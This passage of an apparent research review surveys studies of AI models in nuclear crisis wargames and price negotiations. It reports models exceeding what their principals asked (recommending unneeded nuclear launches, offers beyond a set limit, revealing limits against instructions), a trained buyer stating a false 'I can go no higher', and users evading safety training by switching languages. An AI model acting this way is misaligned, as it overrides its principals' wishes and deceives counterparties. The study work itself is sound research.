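Reputation has the least value on the last turn of a resource race, because there are no allies and the opponent will never get another move. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that turn was about the deadline, the territory and certain defeat. This is consistent with scenario compliance, and also with skilled play in a game that rewards only winning. The wording of the prompts and the scoring are enough to explain the missing concessions without assuming a general reluctance to give way. However, the design can't rule out such a reluctance, because no game removed the pressure.

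### How much twenty-one games can show

Choices within a game share a prompt and a history, so they are far from independent, and zero concessions in about 650 choices is weaker evidence than it sounds. Counting games is safer. If one game in ten normally contained a concession, 21 games would still pass without one about 11 per cent of the time (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result rules out only the possibility that more than roughly 13 per cent of games would contain a concession.

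The evidence from individual scenarios is much weaker, because the 21 games covered seven scenarios, an average of three games each. Even if half of all resource races contained a concession, a set of three would contain none about one time in eight. If the deadline games were spread evenly across scenarios, about nine of them had no outside observers, and nine games without a concession rule out only rates above roughly 28 per cent. Concessions are therefore probably not common in such games, but there are too few games to tell whether removing the allies makes them somewhat more likely.

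Some of the paper's tallies are also inconsistent. One table lists eight comeback victories in 21 games, while a later passage gives twelve, or 35 per cent, which would imply about 34 games. The count of concessions is simpler and the same throughout, and anyone can check it against Payne's public code and results.

There were no human players. Several people in the Hacker News discussion suspected that humans would behave much the same if they had the same briefing and knew it was a game. They may be right, since a person playing Payne's game could not have made a trade like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis either, part of which the two governments kept secret. Panda and Reddie object to using games between language models to learn about human conflict, because the players' behaviour is evidence only about the models. Their objection matters little to anyone studying the models,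 but a comparison with Kennedy or Khrushchev needs more evidence than these transcripts.

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that open-ended wargames are useful for exposing failures in language models but cannot establish that a model is safe to use. Payne's games work well as a stress test. Three models with quite different styles of play all left a quarter of the available moves unused, and GPT-5.2's caution disappeared under a deadline. These results would matter to a company planning to let a model advise on disputes with a time limit.

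It would have to repeat the test on its own model, because newer models have replaced all three of these. Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when the paper came out. By November 2026, Fitoussi was asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 crisis questions in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), and the model's willingness to strike depended heavily on the nationality of the enemy civilians. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Opus 5.5, although the same company makes all three.

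## Crisis games with the wording, rules or training changed

Payne gave every leader a reason not to yield, so his games cannot show which reason mattered. Other researchers have changed one part of a crisis game at a time, such as the players' goals or the language of the prompt. Most of them counted attacks, and few counted concessions. Attack counts alone cannot establish whether a model will back down, because a model can be restrained without ever conceding, as GPT-5.2 was in Payne's games.

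### Giving one side a goal

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. They expected escalation because Payne and others had found so much of it. At first they let the players set their own aims, and the models avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and there were nuclear strikes.

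A compromise would not meet Red's objective, so a player that takes the objective literally has no reason to concede. Refusing for that reason would be scenario compliance, and it could easily happen outside wargames. For example, a customer may tell an agent to get a full refund when she would happily accept 80 per cent.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not say whether Red kept its new weapons in the last one. They also let players write any move, whereas Payne's models chose from a list, so they cannot tell which difference explains the calmer games. They say that Payne attributes escalation to the models, and that Panda and Reddie attribute it to the training text. League and Dawson suspect the goals that a game sets. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. Free-form moves would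 also allow ambiguous retreats that a fixed list leaves out.

In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model could hold to a course simply because the historical figure did.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already tested removing the nations' goals from the prompt in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In their game, copies of one model played eight nations for fourteen days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions without the goals. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no clear change, but they had almost never taken such actions even with the goals. A warning that a nuclear strike would permanently shut down the agent it hit made no clear difference.

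A prompt can also make a model more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this game with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. They kept the original scoring, from −2 for a peaceful move such as opening negotiations to 60 for a nuclear strike. When they asked the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the nuclear strikes stopped. The request added fewer than fifty words to a prompt of about 1,800. Adding a summary of research on escalation, of about the same length, lowered the score by only 8 per cent.

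Making the model's output less random lowered the average score almost as much, to 3.33. That is a reason to be careful with these scores. One nuclear strike cancels out thirty peaceful moves, so a model that chooses erratically will look aggressive.

### The Greenland game

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) gave their players an explicit option to concede. They simulated the American attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, with models playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of a game's five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, including a cooperative offer, economic pressure and a concession.

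Adl and Williams report 3,604 games with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but when they checked 3,615 files, they classed only 2,185 as real model runs. A stand-in program had produced 1,160 of the others, and the origin of the rest was uncertain. They base their main conclusions on the English-language files, about 85 per cent of which are real.

They then worked backwards from the choices to the preferences that could explain them. In their model, a player likes actions that bring it gains or repay others for how they have behaved. It dislikes actions that create inequality, break norms or contradict its own earlier commitments. Each consideration has a weight, and the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

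exp(*α*·gain + *β*·reciprocity − *γ*·inequality − *δ*·norm violation − *η*·contradiction).

A computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

The weight *η* comes closest to measuring commitment behaviour. Suppose two actions are otherwise equal, but one contradicts what the player said in the previous round. If *η* is 0, the player picks between them at random, and if *η* is 2, it picks the consistent action about 88 per cent of the time. The estimates ranged from 0.30 for Kimi K2.6 to 2.77 for Grok 4.2, so they would pick the consistent action about 57 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. But a high *η* need not mean a refusal to concede, because keeping a promise of restraint counts just as much as carrying out a threat.

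The estimates are also not very reliable. Adl and Williams tested the method on artificial choices with known weights, and *η* was estimated least accurately of the five, with an average error slightly larger than the whole range of true values. They trust the ranking of the models more than the estimates themselves.

The published weights pool all six roles, so they do not show whether *η* depends on the role, but a simpler measure suggests that it might. Adl and Williams list how often each model contradicted its earlier commitments in each role. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was about 20 per cent for Greenland, 9 per cent for Denmark and between 3 and 5 per cent for the other four roles. Seven of the eight models contradicted themselves most often as Greenland. These figures include the stand-in program's output, and they come from an automatic text search that may work better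 on the language of some roles than others. If the pattern holds in the real runs, a general habit of consistency cannot fully explain firmness, because the same model contradicts itself much more often when it plays Greenland, the small territory under pressure.

The share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 per cent with a neutral prompt to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American acquisition as a real possibility. It rose for all eight models, least for Claude Opus 4.7 and most for Kimi K2.6. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the share was 10.9 per cent, almost the same as with the neutral prompt. Adl and Williams tested the legal and coercive framings in separate games, so their conclusion that the first can offset the second still needs testing with a prompt that contains both.

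There is little evidence on concessions. Adl and Williams looked for games in which the United States used no pressure and still obtained a concession, or gains of equal value, from Denmark or Greenland. They found 58, but 49 of these were in Danish or Chinese, and no file in those languages counted as a real model run. That leaves 9 of 2,037 English games, or 0.4 per cent. The count also excludes every concession made under pressure, which would be the most useful evidence about firmness.

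### The same crisis for different states

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise a state in 76 crisis scenarios. The models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. They recommended no escalation in between 32 per cent (GLM-4.7) and 58 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of their answers. GPT-5.2, which never chose a listed concession in Payne's games, did so in 36 per cent. The two results are compatible because a state can decline to escalate without conceding anything. Each scenario was also a single question, so the model had no earlier threat of its own to withdraw.

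The advice depended heavily on which state the models were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made less difference, at most 8 percentage points for any model. The models seem to have drawn on information about each state, since simply overvaluing whichever side they served should have made them about equally forceful for all of them. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be reasonable, because some states do threaten early nuclear use.

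The answers also varied between runs. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 11 per cent of these prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. A few games per scenario can therefore be misleading about how a model behaves.

Jensen and colleagues also describe one of the few comparisons with people. In that 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues put models and national-security experts through a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed.

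### Reasoning in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advises a state called Alpha on the last move of a ten-round contest with Beta over a resource. The first nine rounds are fixed. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch wins the game at once with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt includes the line "Your leadership expects you to WIN" and does not mention civilians or morality.

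The table shows how often the models recommended a launch in English and in Japanese, with thirty runs for each figure.

| Model | Alpha losing badly | Both sides level | Alpha winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
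| Five other models | 93–100% → 93–100% | 83–100% → 87–100% | 79–100% → 85–100% |

An adviser comes closest to having to back down when Alpha is losing, because rejecting the nuclear launch then means accepting defeat. In one Japanese answer, Opus made this point and called a one-sided nuclear strike a question of moral principle. Switching to Japanese made Opus more willing to lose, but in this answer it still recommended full-scale conventional war, the highest level short of nuclear weapons, and offered Beta nothing.

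When Alpha is winning easily, a launch gains nothing its leaders asked for. They wanted more of the resource than Beta, and Alpha already held 55 per cent against 10. Beta could gain nothing if Alpha matched Beta's highest conventional level. Five models still recommended a launch in most runs. In one English run, Sonnet justified it by writing that "the mission is to maximize control", which goes beyond the leaders' request. This looks like over-advocacy, though the prompt's emphasis on winning may have encouraged it.

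Touchent also varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Sonnet and the scenario in which Alpha is winning easily. With an English prompt, launches occurred in 40 per cent of runs when there was no instruction about the language of the analysis, 93 per cent when the model was told to write all analysis in English, and 37 per cent when it was told to write it in Japanese. The gap between the two instructions therefore comes mostly from the English one, which more than doubled the launch rate. With a Japanese prompt, the rate was 80 per cent with the English instruction and 7 per cent with the Japanese one.

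Sonnet used moral vocabulary more often in Japanese, but even in English it was more restrained when it used such words. In the thirty English runs where Alpha was winning easily, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 that contained moral terms and in 11 of the 17 that did not. This does not show that the moral terms caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasons and its decision together.

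Most of the five unaffected models launched nearly every time in English, so switching to Japanese could make little difference. The exception, Gemini Flash 3, held back in about a fifth of the English runs in which Alpha was winning easily, but it was no more cautious in Japanese.

The payoffs and the order to win were the same in every language, so scenario compliance cannot fully explain the behavior of the models that hesitate. A trained habit of siding with the user cannot fully explain it either, unless the habit is weaker in Japanese. That is possible, since Touchent cites earlier work in which users got around a model's safety training by switching languages.

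### Before and after training from human feedback

Rivera and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Base, which had no assistant training. The other four models in their study were all trained with human feedback. The table shows results for the scenario that starts without a conflict. It also includes the small model that Elbaum and Panter tested, which could follow instructions but, by their account, was not trained with human feedback.

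| Model | Human feedback | Nuclear strikes, share of actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | No | 7.1% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | Yes | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | Yes | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | about 0.3% | 6.4 |

GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons far more often than any other model, so people often describe it as the most escalatory. GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average escalation score in all three of the study's scenarios, though the differences were within the statistical error. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions, and the score adds them up, so many milder actions can outweigh a few strikes.

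The most useful comparison is between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4, presumably the same model before and after assistant training. GPT-4's escalation score was about half that of GPT-4-Base, and Rivera and colleagues report that it was the only model to make more than limited use of de-escalation. This is evidence against the idea that assistant training makes models more aggressive, and it fits Payne's guess that human feedback made GPT-5.2 more restrained. It is weaker evidence on whether the training makes models unwilling to concede, which the study did not measure.

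GPT-4-Base is a single model that has not learned to follow instructions, so its results are weak evidence even about aggression. It may have understood the game poorly. One of its justifications for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it." Two of the 27 available actions were nuclear strikes, so a player choosing at random would launch one 7.4 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4-Base did. Its choices were not purely random, since it sent about three messages for every nuclear strike, while a random player would send about one message for every two strikes. But confusion could still explain much of its behaviour. It also played without the log of past actions, which did not fit in its shorter prompt, although removing the log from other models' prompts made no significant difference.

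The rest of the table gives little support to the idea that human feedback consistently raises or lowers a model's score. The four models trained with human feedback range from 4.4 to 20.9, a wider gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base. Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained without human feedback, scored lower than GPT-4. The comparison is loose because Mistral-7B-Instruct is a different, much smaller model tested in a partial repeat of the game, but it suggests that a model can be fairly restrained without this training.

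The effect of training may also depend on the topic. Adl and Williams cite a 2025 study by Kim and Kim, which found that training with human feedback suppressed surface bias on domestic political topics but left geopolitical biases largely intact in the models' underlying probabilities.

Developers of open-weight models often publish versions from before and after assistant training, which would allow a better test. A researcher could give both versions the same dispute, including a concession that the principal would clearly want, and add a few worked examples so that the earlier version understands the format. Shuffling the list of moves would show whether that version was choosing by content or by position. If only the trained version turned down the concession, that would be direct evidence that assistant training causes firmness.

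## How far models move in price bargaining

Unlike the crisis games, price bargaining has a bargaining zone and offers that show in dollars how far each side has moved. In most of the experiments below, no outsider watches and the two sides never meet again, so an agent has no reputation to protect.

### A house sale at the seller's minimum

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had language models negotiate the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so the bargaining zone was $10,000 wide. Neither side knew the other's limit. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself. The human results come from an earlier experiment with the same house.

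| | Median price | Seller's share of the $10,000 | Rigidity index, seller | Rigidity index, buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.58 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.74 | 0.22 |

People usually settled on a price in the middle. Two of the models typically sold at the seller's minimum, which left the seller no better off than if it had kept the house. When Shah and colleagues allowed numerical offers but no conversation, the prices were almost the same.

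The last two columns are harder to understand because GPT-4o-mini's seller gave up the whole zone but has a slightly higher rigidity index than the human sellers, who kept half.

### What the rigidity index measures

Shah and colleagues fit a curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b*·tanh(*ax* − *c*).

Here *x* is the turn number and *y* is the offer. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so the offers start near one price, shift, and level off near another. The price midway between the two is *d*, and *b* is half the difference between them. The value of *a* sets how quickly the offers shift, and it is negative if they fall. The offers change fastest at turn *c*/*a*.

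With prices in thousands of dollars, a seller with *d* = 230, *b* = 5, *a* = −1 and *c* = −3 offers 234.8, 233.8, 230, 226.2 and 225.2 over five turns. The price barely drops at first, then falls quickly in the middle and levels off just above the seller's minimum.

The fast part of the curve lies between its two sharpest bends, which are 1.32/|*a*| turns apart. (The paper places these bends where the speed has dropped to half its peak, but that would make the gap 1.76/|*a*|. The figure of 1.32 corresponds to two-thirds of the peak.) The rigidity index is the share of the negotiation that lies outside this fast part:

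1 − 1.32/(|*a*|·*T*),

where *T* is the number of turns. For the seller above, it is 1 − 1.32/5 = 0.74, the same as for GPT-4o-mini's seller, although this seller has conceded nearly everything it could.

The index measures how suddenly an agent concedes, not how much, because the formula does not include the size of the concession, *b*. A seller who moved only from $230,500 to $229,500 with the same timing would also score 0.74, while one who gave up the full $10,000 in even steps would score close to zero. The index has no definite value for a seller who never moved, because *b* is zero and any *a* fits equally well. Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats its offer, which is a different quantity.

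This confusion affects their reading of the buyers too. They take the GPT-4.1-mini buyer's score of 0.008 as a sign of over-compliance, but that buyer typically got the house for the lowest price the seller could accept. One unusual offer could also change the index a lot, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the negotiations lasted only five or six turns. The prices are therefore better evidence of who gave way.

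### Strong and weak positions

Some of the sellers revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. The prompts may also have contributed to the price of $225,000. Shah and colleagues published prompts for a later part of the study, in which the buyer's "target price" is $225,000, also the seller's minimum. If the first experiment used the same target, a buyer that stuck to $225,000 was following its prompt, and the seller could accept without going below its minimum. The buyer's behavior would then be scenario compliance, and the seller's would be weak bargaining. Both sides were copies of GPT-4.1-mini, so the model that gave way as a seller also got the lowest permitted price as a buyer, and the result does not show that it is soft in general.

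The later part of the study varied how much each side needed the deal. A strong seller had a house in high demand and was in no hurry. A weak seller was selling in a recession and wanted to liquidate the property "come what may". Each of the four models played both versions, with and without a description of the house. In seven of the eight comparisons, the strong and weak sellers got the same median price. In the eighth, o4-mini got $226,300 from a strong position and $235,000 from a weak one.

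Buyers were hardly more sensitive to their bargaining position. A weak buyer, with a growing family and no other house in view, should have paid more than a strong buyer with several alternatives. The weak buyer paid more in two of the eight comparisons, less in two, and the same in four.

This is partly excusable because the prompts kept the limits at $225,000 and $235,000 throughout. A seller with a poor outside option would ordinarily have a lower minimum, so a model that relied only on the stated limit had less reason to respond to the recession. But a seller in a hurry should still have accepted a lower price between those limits.

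The description of the house, which included the prices of three nearby sales, made a bigger difference than the scenario. GPT-4.1-mini's median price across the six scenarios was always $225,000 without the description and between $230,000 and $233,800 with it. Liang and Xu's models responded strongly to patience given as a number in the prompt, whereas these models mostly ignored patience described in a story. This is only a hint, because the models also differ, but a principal with a good alternative might do better to give the agent a figure than an explanation.

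### Thirteen models against the same script

When a model bargains with a copy of itself, it is hard to tell whether a bad price comes from a weak seller or a strong buyer. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having each model bargain against a script. The script has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance, and fixed rules determine its every offer. GPT-5.2 puts the offers into words but cannot change them. Each of thirteen models played the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, no price fell within both sides' limits.

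Where a deal was possible, twelve of the models reached one at least 95 per cent of the time. Their share of the available gains ranged from 52 per cent (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro) to 69 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). The exception was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which reached a deal only 52 per cent of the time and captured 19 per cent of the gains.

Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five groups by bargaining style: those that open hard and hold, open hard and then concede, stay near the middle, or mostly accept, and those they call refusers. Each model kept its style against six kinds of counterparty, including a hostile one.

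Bargaining hard was separate from respecting the principal's limit. Doubao conceded quickly and got poor terms, but respected its limit. GLM-5.1 opened aggressively and got the best terms per deal of any model, but it sometimes made offers beyond its own limit when the two sides' limits left no room for a deal. Those offers never led to a deal, partly because the scripted counterparty never went beyond its own limit, so GLM-5.1 would have had to close the whole gap itself. A more flexible counterparty might have closed part of it.

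In price bargaining, the refuser, GPT-4o-mini, comes closest to the agents that never back down, but the reason seems to be poor skill. Zhang and colleagues told the models the counterparty's true limit, urgency and stance. This barely helped GPT-4o-mini, so its refusals did not come from misjudging the other side, as the overconfident litigants did. In another version, where the agent also had to consider costs and resale value, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66 per cent of the negotiations and lost money on 32.6 per cent of the deals it made. An agent with too much zeal for its principal might walk away that often, but it would have no reason to accept deals that lose money.

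It also did worse than a very stubborn script. Zhang and colleagues ran three simple scripts that gave up 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. Even the slowest reached a deal in 92 per cent of the cases where one was possible, because the counterparty made most of the concessions. But against this counterparty the fastest script captured the most, with 39 per cent of the gains compared with 27 per cent for the slowest.

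A model's style may also be specific to one kind of game. GPT-4o-mini conceded everything as a seller in the house sale. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a buyer that offered $480, then $475, then $450, before going back to $480 and closing the deal. Seen alone, the falling offers might suggest that the buyer was getting tougher.

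### Opening high and then conceding

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* had five models from 2025 negotiate against one another over consumer goods 15,000 times, as both buyers and sellers. It measures an agent's concession in each round as the share of the gap between the agent's current offer and its limit that it gives up.

The results suggest that buyers who concede quickly capture less of the gains and reach fewer deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 67 per cent of the distance per round, the most of any buyer. It captured 24 per cent of the gains and reached a deal in 86 per cent of the cases where one was possible, both the lowest figures among the five buyers. OpenAI's o3, which conceded least, captured 47 per cent and reached a deal in 98 per cent. Conceding quickly can lose deals because a buyer that soon reaches its limit has nothing left to offer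 and has to leave if the seller is still asking for more.

The pattern was different for sellers, among whom o3 conceded the most per round and also earned the most, 77 per cent of the gains. It could do both because it opened at about three times its minimum, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. With a minimum of $100, o3 would open at $304 and, after giving up 55 per cent of the distance to its minimum, ask for $192. A seller with the same minimum that opened at $210 and gave up 43 per cent would then ask for $163.

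Neither the concession rate nor the rigidity index measures how much an agent finally gives away. The prompts also recommended ambitious openings and gradual concessions, so the models were partly following instructions when they bargained this way. The models differed in how well they carried out that advice.

### A slow schedule

Oh and colleagues changed how quickly the buyer conceded while keeping the model the same. Normally, the model chose its own offers. In a second condition, a program set the offers, starting at half the buyer's budget and rising in equal steps to the full budget, and the model wrote the messages.

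Six recent models buying a single product reached a deal 96.4 per cent of the time on average when they chose their own offers. The averages imply that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash closed almost every deal, and that two smaller open-weight models closed about nine in ten. When the offers followed the program's schedule instead, the average fell to 36.2 per cent. Some sellers lost patience and left, and other negotiations went on without reaching a deal.

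The slow schedule sometimes helped the buyer. Oh and colleagues score each buyer out of about 3 for its share of the gains, how far it brought the price down from the first asking price, and whether it got the right product. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.85 with its own offers and 1.42 on the schedule, where it reached a deal in only half of its negotiations. If a failed negotiation scores zero, as the figures suggest, those deals scored about 2.8 each. Sonnet 4.5 reached a deal in 67 per cent of its negotiations on the schedule, and its average rose from 1.46 to 1.86. The schedule was too firm for GPT-5.1 but helped Sonnet 4.5 because sellers stayed more often when Sonnet 4.5 was the buyer.

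### Soft sellers and first prices

Cosentino and colleagues also found that sellers were more accommodating than buyers. Their agents, copies of Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the interior and the warranty. The agents knew what the other side wanted but seldom gained from it. When the two sides wanted different options, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers received almost nothing in return. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average between cases where the seller gave way on the car's model or interior and cases where the buyer did.

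Telling the seller what the buyer wanted improved the buyer's result and worsened the seller's, because the seller used the information to work out what to give.

In the 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods, sellers captured most of the gains in nearly every pairing, so they are not the softer side in every game. The seller named the first price in those negotiations, which probably helped. The first price largely set the final one in the car sales too. When Oh and colleagues let the buyer open instead, two of three Gemini models paid less on average, but the third paid about $10 more. An opening price can't explain why the car sellers gave up interiors and warranties for nothing, so some of their softness seems to come from the seller's role.

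A weak seller can be expensive for its principal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared strong and weak models bargaining over cars, electronics and property. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the average price was 14 per cent lower than when R1 sold to a copy of itself. When weak models bought from R1, they paid only 1 to 2 per cent more than R1 did.

### Refusing good deals and accepting bad ones

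Zhu and colleagues gave buyers five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget no sensible deal exists and the buyer should leave, but weak models often failed to. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent as a seller. Better models, such as GPT-4.1 and o3, did each in between about 0.5 and 3 per cent of cases.

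The same study reports deadlocks, in which the two sides talked for thirty rounds without agreeing or breaking off. This happened mostly to weak buyers with very low budgets, who kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price. When the budget is below the seller's cost, no deal is possible, so the buyer loses none by holding out, but it is a mistake to keep negotiating.

When given large budgets, several older models paid more than the retail price, typically after telling the seller how much they could spend. Buyers with the largest budgets also got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest. This is partly because a buyer with $85 for a $100 item cannot buy it within budget without a discount of at least 15 per cent.

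The table compares how often agents missed a possible deal with how often they accepted one beyond their own limit.

| Study and models | No deal, though one was possible | Deal beyond the agent's own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, twelve recent models | 0.1–4.9% | 0–0.2% of cases with no bargaining zone |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | None in cases with no bargaining zone |
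| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five models from 2025 | 2.0–13.6% | Under 1% with a bargaining zone, up to 2.3% without |
| Cosentino and colleagues, Qwen3-235B | 5–22% | Impossible under the rules |
| Zhu and colleagues, nine older models | Not separated from cases where no deal was possible | 0.4–11.8% over budget, 0.3–7.9% below cost |

All but the weakest models refuse good deals more often than they accept bad ones, if a bad deal means one that is worse than no deal. Apart from GPT-4o-mini's, the highest rates of refusing good deals are in the car sales. Cosentino and colleagues set each side's limit at its worst permitted contract, so almost any agreement would have been better than none, yet up to 22 per cent of the negotiations failed. These figures are unstable, as the failure rate was 13 per cent in one batch of 100 negotiations and 5 per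 cent in another under identical conditions.

Averages can also hide how much a model's behaviour depends on the counterparty. As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 2.3 per cent of the cases with no bargaining zone, but in 11.5 per cent when the buyer was o3.

Strong models accept poor deals, though still better than no deal, far more often than they miss possible ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 missed fewer than 1 per cent of the possible deals but earned only 67 per cent of what a computed best strategy earned. Doubao missed 0.1 per cent and earned 57 per cent. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the terms they accepted. Every model captured a share 1 to 6 percentage points smaller when the counterparty's messages reflected its real stance than when they were neutral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led models to concede too much.

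An agent can hold out too long even if it eventually reaches a deal. The agents in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations kept only 66 per cent of the possible gains once delay is counted.

### Training an agent to bargain for profit

If assistant training affects how firmly a model bargains, other kinds of training should be able to change that firmness. Two projects from April 2026 used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned the most reward.

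Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the language model Qwen3-30B-Instruct to act as a buyer. The seller was the same model without this training. The buyer's reward was its share of the gains if it made a deal, zero if it didn't, and −1 if it offered more than its budget. A buyer that gets half the gains in 60 per cent of negotiations therefore earns the same average reward as one that gets a third of the gains in 90 per cent, if the rest end without a deal.

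The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. By about the twelfth round of training, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. Its average reward hardly rose for several rounds, because a few excellent deals and many failures offset each other. It then raised its opening offers, and more negotiations ended in deals again. From about the thirtieth round it lowered its opening offers again but kept the seller talking, and about 90 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal.

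| Buyer | Deals reached | Share of the gains, per deal | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0% |

In one example, a buyer could spend up to $56 on an item listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and jumped to $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and wrote "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The trained model raised its offer by more than the untrained one did, $20 compared with $6, but it started much lower. Its claim was false, since it could have offered $26 more. Because the seller accepted, the example does not show whether the buyer would have held at $30.

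The trained buyer's style lost it deals against a tougher seller, GPT-5.4. It reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer, but it still earned about twice as much. The paper gives 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share per deal. Both cannot be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed, but the trained buyer comes out well ahead under either interpretation.

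Liu and colleagues also had sellers beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. They describe ordinary models as prone to "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller. But GPT-5.4's reward fell only from 0.40 with the neutral seller to 0.38 with the begging one. It fell to 0.13 with the insulting seller and to zero with the unyielding seller, from whom the trained buyer still earned 0.12.

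The second project, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained models in two stages that had opposite effects. Smaller Qwen3 models first learned to imitate transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, which made most of them firmer. When the 14-billion-parameter model sold to GPT-4.1, the proportion of cases where a deal was possible and it reached one fell from 97 to 49 per cent. It got a larger share of the gains from each deal, but not enough to make up for the lost deals. Before imitation, it captured 39 per cent of the gains per deal, or about 38 per cent overall. Afterwards, even at 68 per cent per deal, the top of the range reported for any group of sales, it would have captured only about 34 per cent overall. But imitation got the weakest buyer better terms and more deals, probably because that model had been bargaining incoherently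 before.

The reinforcement learning stage then undid most of this. The same seller went back to closing 99 per cent of the possible deals and captured 40 per cent of the gains. The paper attributes this to the reward, which gave the agent nothing for its outcome if it walked away and something for almost any deal. That cannot fully explain the change, because Liu and colleagues' buyer became firmer under a reward with the same feature. The second project also trained against a stronger opponent and gave up to 1.5 points for well-formed messages and consistent offers, but at most 1 for the deal itself. Either difference might have weakened the incentive to hold out.

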